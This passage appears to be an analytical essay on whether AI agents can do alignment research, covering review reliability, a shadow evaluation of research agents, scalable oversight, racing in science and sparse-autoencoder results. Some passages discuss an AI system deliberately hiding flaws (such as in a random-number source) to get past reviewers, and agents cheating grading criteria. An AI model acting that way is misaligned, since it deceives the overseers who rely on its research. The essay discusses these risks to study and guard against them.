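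His main evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which had two committees review the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet the committees made the same accept-or-reject decision on 77% of the papers.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite the same experiments as evidence that reviewing is unreliable, reporting that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again. Both descriptions are fair, because if each committee accepts a quarter of papers and they disagree on 23%, each rejects almost half of the papers that the other accepts. Two committees that chose at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so 77% agreement is only moderately better than chance.

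Agreement is also the wrong thing to measure if everyone makes the same mistake, because two committees that share a false assumption will agree about the papers that depend on it.

Leike replies that if people can't evaluate alignment research, human researchers have the same problem, because anyone who found a solution couldn't convince the others. This is a good argument against trusting human research while rejecting all AI research. But a trained model is more likely than a human colleague to make mistakes shaped to get past a reviewer, so a reviewer who can check human work well enough may not be able to do the same for the model's. Leike accepts that work designed to deceive may be much harder to check. For instance, an AI system could hide a flaw in the source of random numbers used in training, where a reviewer might never look. He adds that if reviewers can't safely run a piece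 of code, rewriting it may be easier than finding what is wrong with it.

His later post, *Alignment is not solved*, suggests ways around the problem. Researchers have already found measures for several parts of the field, and they could write grading criteria for others, improving the criteria whenever agents found a way to cheat. They could also let agents try many things, keep the most interesting findings and have agents replicate those repeatedly.

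How well repeated checks work depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose agents produce 1,000 findings, of which ten are right. Reviewers accept nine of the right findings and 5% of the 990 wrong ones, or about 50, so around 85% of the accepted findings are wrong. A second check that is equally good and independent would leave about eight right findings and two or three wrong ones. If the second checker misses the same errors as the first, all 50 wrong findings pass.

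A reader commenting on Leike's post made much the same objection. The reader argued that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and that a field relying on one model, or a few similar ones, would lose much of that correction. The reader added that people can't isolate the fuzzy judgements in a project and check only those.

### Theory as a second filter

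Resolution wants to check ideas with both mathematics and experiments, which are likely to fail in different ways. Its agents would develop theories, use them to make predictions and test those predictions in experiments. A wrong idea would have to pass both checks to be accepted. The founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and that even a rough proof is worth hundreds.

In the example with 1,000 findings, this is meant to make the second check independent of the first. The idea is sound within limits, because a mistake in a proof probably has a different cause from a mistake in an experiment. The founders also suggest having models from different families check each other's work.

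Neither filter removes the need for judgement, because somebody has to decide which theorem to prove. The founders say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They hope to prove, under certain assumptions about training, that a method such as debate reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level. But they don't expect to prove this for neural networks, and they acknowledge that their theories will be simplified models. If agents choose a poor simplification, the proof and the experiments built on it could both succeed and still reveal little about the real system. The two checks would then share a flaw that verifying the proof by computer would not detect.

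Resolution doesn't claim to have answered the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, and its plan is best read as the work of people who accept much of the paper's argument. Two of Resolution's founders, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, co-wrote the paper. The founders cite the concerns raised in it and say they are not confident that automation will work in time, even with agents that aren't scheming.

### Two questions with unpublished answers

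There is little direct evidence on how well AI agents handle research that a program can't score. Developers have sometimes submitted AI-written papers to conferences. In 2025, one of three manuscripts from the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above a workshop's acceptance threshold, and a larger conference accepted a paper by another system, Zochi. Kirgis and colleagues warn that because papers are cheap to produce, a developer can submit many and report only the successes.

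They tried a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked one or more of the paper's authors to review the result. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had already spent months on the question.

One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike its training data. Only the first bears directly on alignment. Both require experiments as well as ideas, so this was not a test of purely conceptual research, but the agents had to decide for themselves what to test and what would count as an answer.

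Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for AI model fees, and further credit for experiments. The reviewers gave the personas paper a 2 and the other paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and both scores were clear rejections.

The agents did well at the practical work. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and humans helped them with only one serious software fault. Before the trial, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones. This fits Leike's report that Claude models have passed his team's interview on research brainstorming since Sonnet 3.7.

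The agents ran into trouble when their first ideas failed. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, using small or artificial datasets. It then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a huge leap from a few failed attempts.

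Both agents also had AI reviewers, whose comments included many of the objections the human reviewers later made. In about 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They never started over with a different approach, although both finished with more than half of their model-fee budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent found a better dataset but spent its whole budget in just over two days and again produced a weak paper with no new contribution.

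Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The reviewers may also have been biased, because they knew that an AI system had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and are co-authors of the study. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. AI reviewers made similar complaints, which makes bias a less likely explanation for the rejections, although those reviewers might have rejected any paper. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed instead. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't use Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its research abilities, and they plan to repeat the work with newer models.

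Agents did much better in Anthropic's scored experiments, and the scoring may explain why. An agent that drops ideas quickly can do well if it has a reliable score for deciding which ones to drop. The agents in this trial had to design their own tests, and they gave up good questions because those tests were poor.

The trial is only weak evidence about hidden errors, because the errors here were easy to see. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented results to make them look better. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too readily. But few AI-written papers would get reviewers who had spent months on the same question, and for a new question there are no such reviewers. Researchers could learn more by giving papers like these to ordinary reviewers for a few hours and counting how many of the experts' objections those reviewers missed.

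### Training on questions that people can check

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways of preparing agents for judgements that people can't reliably rate. One is to train them on related tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. Suppose developers want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since both tasks seem to require understanding what makes models lie.

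If the existing tests measure honesty poorly, however, the agent will only learn to predict the results of poor tests. Developers also couldn't tell whether the skill had carried over to the agent's new experiments, because they would have to judge those experiments, which is the task they needed help with.

Carlsmith suggests studying how models generalise across smaller steps in difficulty. If people can check physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. Good results would be some evidence that it could solve problems at the third. This is sensible, but it assumes that going from the second level to the third is like going from the first to the second, which nobody can check. A good theory of how neural networks generalise would make the inference safer. Resolution hopes to contribute to one,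 but its founders describe understanding deep learning as an unfinished scientific project.

### Breaking a judgement into parts

The other approach is scalable oversight, which often divides a hard judgement into easier ones. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, a person may have to judge only the step on which the systems disagree.

Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy; for example, a judge might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model is to the new model. Dividing the work helps if each part is easier than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues say it is an open question how often that is true in alignment. Carlsmith doubts that a crowd of untrained online workers could judge new string theory, however finely the task was divided.

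Combining the answers is even harder. One broken step refutes a logical proof, but a safety assessment combines many probabilities, and the total can be wrong even when each of them is right. If a debater pointed out that ten papers share an assumption, the judge would still have to decide whether to count their results as ten pieces of evidence, one, or something in between, and existing methods offer no good way to decide.

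*Alignment is not solved* reports that Leike's colleagues at Anthropic focused their scalable oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks for a good part of 2025 and made little progress. Their best guess is that careful reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks for which they have trusted answers. If so, the lack of progress may be due more to the available test questions than to the methods.

Bowkis and colleagues propose reducing the amount of evidence people have to combine. One agent would condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and a second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. People could then read the few studies carefully. But if the original papers shared a mistake, the new studies would score best by reproducing it.

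They also suggest a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This would extend auditing games from models to research and give reviewers an estimate of the share of errors they catch, which they now lack. The estimate would probably be too high, since it would cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

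## What faster research costs

Hurrying can make researchers more likely to make mistakes and reviewers more likely to miss them, though both problems existed long before AI systems wrote papers. Faster alignment research may also do harm if its results help companies build more capable AI. Nobody has measured these harms well in alignment, so most of the evidence comes from biology, psychology and medicine.

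### Racing to publish first

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets the most attention. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether this competition makes the work worse. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public database that includes objective quality scores for each structure. The scores measure how detailed the experimental data are, how well the proposed shape fits data the scientists had set aside, and how many of its angles are implausible. Hill and Stein combined the three into one index.

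They also estimated how much scientists wanted to solve each protein's structure by predicting how often others would cite it, using only facts known before the work began, such as the organism the protein came from. They counted two teams as racing if the second had already submitted its structure of the same protein when the first team's became public.

Hill and Stein studied about 16,000 structures, mostly from universities and companies, and compared proteins near the top of the predicted ranking with proteins near the bottom. The sought-after proteins at the top were over 60% more likely to be in a race. Scientists finished the structures of these proteins about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years from data collection, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

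Allowing for proteins' size and complexity, which might make important ones harder to solve, reduced the quality gap by only a tenth. Hill and Stein also studied structural-genomics groups, whose job is to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they have less reason to race. The quality of their structures was only about 0.3 standard deviations lower for the most sought-after proteins than for the least, and they spent slightly longer on the sought-after ones.

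In a survey experiment, 309 structural biologists imagined having early results for a project. Those told that a rival was probably doing the same work expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. Those expecting a rival also planned slightly fewer checks. Only about a tenth of the people invited replied, and their answers were hypothetical, but they fit the database results.

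Other scientists eventually replaced many of the poor structures with better ones, usually by running a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these replacements have cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Taking more care the first time would have cost less.

One remedy, suggested by the structural-genomics groups, is to employ some researchers whose careers don't depend on being first. This need not slow research down. These groups submitted their structures more than a year sooner on average, partly because they seldom wrote a paper before submitting. They also tended to work on simpler proteins, so their example doesn't prove that the same terms would work elsewhere. Telling scientists the actual consequences of losing a race might help too. An earlier study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), found that teams beaten to a result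 were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though they got less attention than the winners.

Alignment researchers have no equivalent of the database's quality scores, so a rushed paper can be hard to tell from a careful one.

### How careless methods spread

Research can get worse even if nobody hurries on purpose or cheats. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 laboratories testing hypotheses, of which only 10% were true. Each laboratory puts in some level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100. More effort produces fewer false positives, but each study takes longer. If *W* is the chance of detecting an effect that is really there, then:

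false-positive rate = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*) × *e*)

In the model, journals accept every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. In each round, an old laboratory closes and a new one opens. The new laboratory copies, with occasional small changes, the methods of one that has earned a lot of credit for its publications.

Suppose *W* is 0.8. A laboratory with the starting effort of 75 then has a false-positive rate of 5%. Over 100 rounds, it runs about 63 studies and publishes eight papers, five of them correct. A laboratory with an effort of 1 has a false-positive rate of 67%. Over the same period, it runs 100 studies and publishes 68 papers, eight of them correct. The low-effort laboratory makes more true discoveries, but readers can't tell them from its 60 false ones. Because it publishes almost nine times as many papers, new laboratories copy it, and careful methods gradually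 disappear.

In this deliberately simple model, employers never read papers, whereas alignment employers can at least ask a candidate's mentor. But the more a field relies on counts of papers and citations, the more it resembles the model. Fast growth could also speed up the process, since new groups learn their methods from whichever groups look successful.

Psychology and related fields offer some evidence that poor methods persist. In 1962 a widely cited paper warned psychologists that most of their studies were too small to detect the effects they were looking for. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of research published between 1960 and 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period.

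### How long wrong results can last

Individual results can also go unchallenged for years. For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), a large group of volunteers called the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the repeats, and the effects in the repeats were half as large on average.

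A failed repeat doesn't prove that the original was wrong, because the second study can miss a real effect or differ in an important detail. But such a large drop is hard to explain that way. The original studies were from 2008, so psychologists had been able to cite and build on them for about seven years. Most studies are never repeated. Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that researchers have repeated less than 1% of psychological research.

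Brian Nosek, who spoke for the project, said it showed science correcting itself, according to The Psychologist. That is fair, but the correction took a special effort by volunteers who got little individual credit.

Paying for replications may not be enough to keep laboratories careful. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had earned for the paper. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its lowest level, though more slowly, because some careless laboratories always avoided the penalty and published the most.

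*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes how a programmer rebuilt the model from its written description, without first looking at the original code. The results differed in one place because the original program had ignored each laboratory's own tendency to do replications, an error that had gone uncorrected for more than six years. The main conclusion held in the corrected model, but laboratories gradually moved to doing almost nothing but careless replications, which journals always accepted. They returned to new hypotheses once careless work on those earned more credit.

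Kohrt and colleagues doubt that anyone would have found the error by reading the code. Rebuilding a program used to take a lot of work, but AI agents now write research code well, so alignment groups could have them rebuild important experiments from their descriptions much more often. Rebuilding would catch programming errors, but not a misleading proxy.

### What changed in COVID-19 preprints

Before publishing a paper, journals ask other specialists to check it for errors, which can take months. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers posted preprints, which are papers that have not yet been reviewed this way. Comparing preprints with their later versions gives a rough idea of what readers risked by not waiting.

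*Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* examined 139 studies that had more than one version. The abstract's conclusion changed in 24% of them, and the results changed substantially in 21%, meaning that the estimated effect moved by at least 10% or crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance. *The experiences of COVID-19 preprint authors* found similar rates in a survey of about 350 authors whose papers had gone through journal review. About 19% said reviewers' or editors' comments had led them to make major changes to their results, and 21% said the same of their discussion or conclusions.

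Reviewers didn't cause all the changes the first study found. In a third of the cases where results changed, the number of participants had changed too, so the authors may just have added data. A changed conclusion also isn't necessarily better. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* found that most of the smaller changes to abstracts neither strengthened nor weakened the main conclusion.

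Someone who read only the first version of a paper would usually have got the same message as someone who waited for a later one. Relying on the first version was probably worth the risk in a pandemic, because further trials soon followed. An alignment researcher who posts an early result may wait much longer for anyone to test it.

### Who checks alignment research

Alignment researchers mostly share work through preprints, company reports and posts on the Alignment Forum, where colleagues criticise it in the comments. Some also submit papers to machine-learning conferences and their workshops. In *An alignment journal features and policies*, the founders of a new journal for the field say that workshops are poor at filtering out weak papers. Posting online is extremely fast, they say, and a few papers get very thorough criticism, but most never get a close reading by an expert, partly because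 universities don't reward that kind of reviewing. The founders have a reason to stress these faults, but their description fits a field whose senior researchers are already short of time.

AI systems are adding to reviewers' workload. In October 2025 the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting computer-science surveys and opinion papers that had not already passed peer review, partly because language models had made them so easy to write. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in one day, far more than reviewers could check quickly, though computers can check some of the proofs. Reviewers of alignment papers seldom have that option, and AI systems may make errors that people don't think to look for.

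The Alignment Journal started inviting papers in 2026 and planned to accept submissions from anyone that October. Its founders said in *An alignment journal coming soon* that they would pay and credit reviewers, and have them write a summary of each paper for readers. Reviewers should warn readers in the summary if the authors haven't shared their code or data.

The journal's editors also want more negative results, including refutations of published work. But much of the field's current work would not qualify, because the editors will normally turn down new benchmarks, most tests of what models can do, and reports of what someone found inside a model, unless the paper also makes a more general theoretical claim.

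Nobody has yet measured whether paid review catches more errors, but the journal could find out fairly easily. It requires authors to post a preprint, so outsiders could compare the preprint with the published version, as researchers did for COVID-19 papers. To find out what payment adds, the editors could also send some papers to a second, unpaid set of reviewers and compare the mistakes each set found.

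### The correction on sparse autoencoders

One popular alignment method has already had a public correction. Interpretability researchers want to know which concepts a model is using, but each concept is usually spread over many of the model's internal values. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the model's internal activity at one moment as a sum:

activity ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activity, called a feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature at that moment. Training keeps nearly all the *f* values at zero. Researchers hoped that each feature would match something people understand, such as an intention to deceive, and that together the features would account for everything the model was doing.

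Interest in sparse autoencoders grew quickly after promising papers in 2023. Scaling them up and studying how they worked became the two main goals of an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In 2024, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, cited recent work that had found the method effective and offered an improved version.

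Nobody knew the true features of a real language model, if it has any, so nobody could check whether sparse autoencoders had found them. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tested the autoencoders indirectly by building detectors for harmful requests and running them on kinds of jailbreak the detectors had not seen in training. Detectors that used the autoencoder's features did worse than a linear probe, a simple classifier that needs little computation and reads the model's internal activity directly. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

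It also took account of other disappointing results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where sparse autoencoders had an advantage and found that simpler methods did about as well or better. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how encouraging results kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a good simple method to compare against. In 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

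Marks, who worked on the auditing game with the chocolate recipes, argued that the DeepMind test didn't show that the features were wrong, because even a perfect autoencoder might not have produced better detectors. He thought some of these failures should lower confidence in interpretability as a whole, because they showed that simpler methods were better than expected. The DeepMind team still thought sparse autoencoders could help suggest ideas about what a model is doing, which researchers could then test in other ways.

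The correction came about two years after the first promising papers, which is quick by psychology's standards. DeepMind's researchers helped by choosing a task with a score, comparing their method with a simple alternative, and being willing to report that their method did worse. Informal publishing also helped, because it let them share results they hadn't thought suitable for a paper. Researchers could have run the same comparison in 2023, so a funder who wants faster corrections could ask for such a comparison before paying to scale up a new method.

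### Whether training on human feedback helped safety

Correct alignment research may still do harm if it makes AI systems more capable or more profitable. The longest argument about this concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Paul Christiano originated at OpenAI. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the original model to get high ratings from the reward model. The method was meant to teach AI systems goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down.

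The method also made language models much better products. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times larger. Later that year it released ChatGPT, which used the same approach.

Critics say that ChatGPT's success drew money and talented people into building more powerful AI, leaving alignment researchers less time. They add that ChatGPT's training method can hide problems, because it also rewards answers that only look right.

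Christiano and other defenders reply that companies badly wanted usable models and would soon have found another way to make them, for example by training on examples of good answers. If so, the method made commercial AI arrive only slightly sooner. Defenders also say that researchers had to get this simple method working before they could study its failures or develop better forms of oversight. Pachocki also counts the method as progress in alignment.

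Defenders of the work on human feedback training argue that companies would soon have found another way, but if so, the work's counterfactual benefit shrinks along with its harm. For example, if somebody else would have developed the technique a year later, safety researchers would also have been able to study it a year later.

The method helped alignment researchers only if it saved them more time than they lost by its bringing dangerous AI closer. If it saved them a year of work, they gained six months if it brought dangerous AI six months closer, but lost a year if it brought dangerous AI two years closer. Nobody has a good estimate of either the time saved or the time lost. The commercial benefit is easier to see because customers paid for it, but it isn't necessarily larger than the benefit to alignment research.

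The same question applies to AI research agents. Anthropic's agents improved safety scores by trying many training methods, and a company could use similar agents to improve programming scores instead. Griffin's point about feedback suggests that capabilities researchers might gain more from such agents, because they can test their results more directly than alignment researchers can.

Alignment groups have tried a few precautions. The Alignment Journal won't accept a paper just because it improves a model's other abilities, and Resolution plans to screen its results before publishing them. Neither has reported how much these measures limit its contribution to capabilities. *Safetywashing* advises keeping safety goals separate from general ability, but even that might not have stopped human feedback training, which made models far more useful while teaching them little they didn't already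 know.
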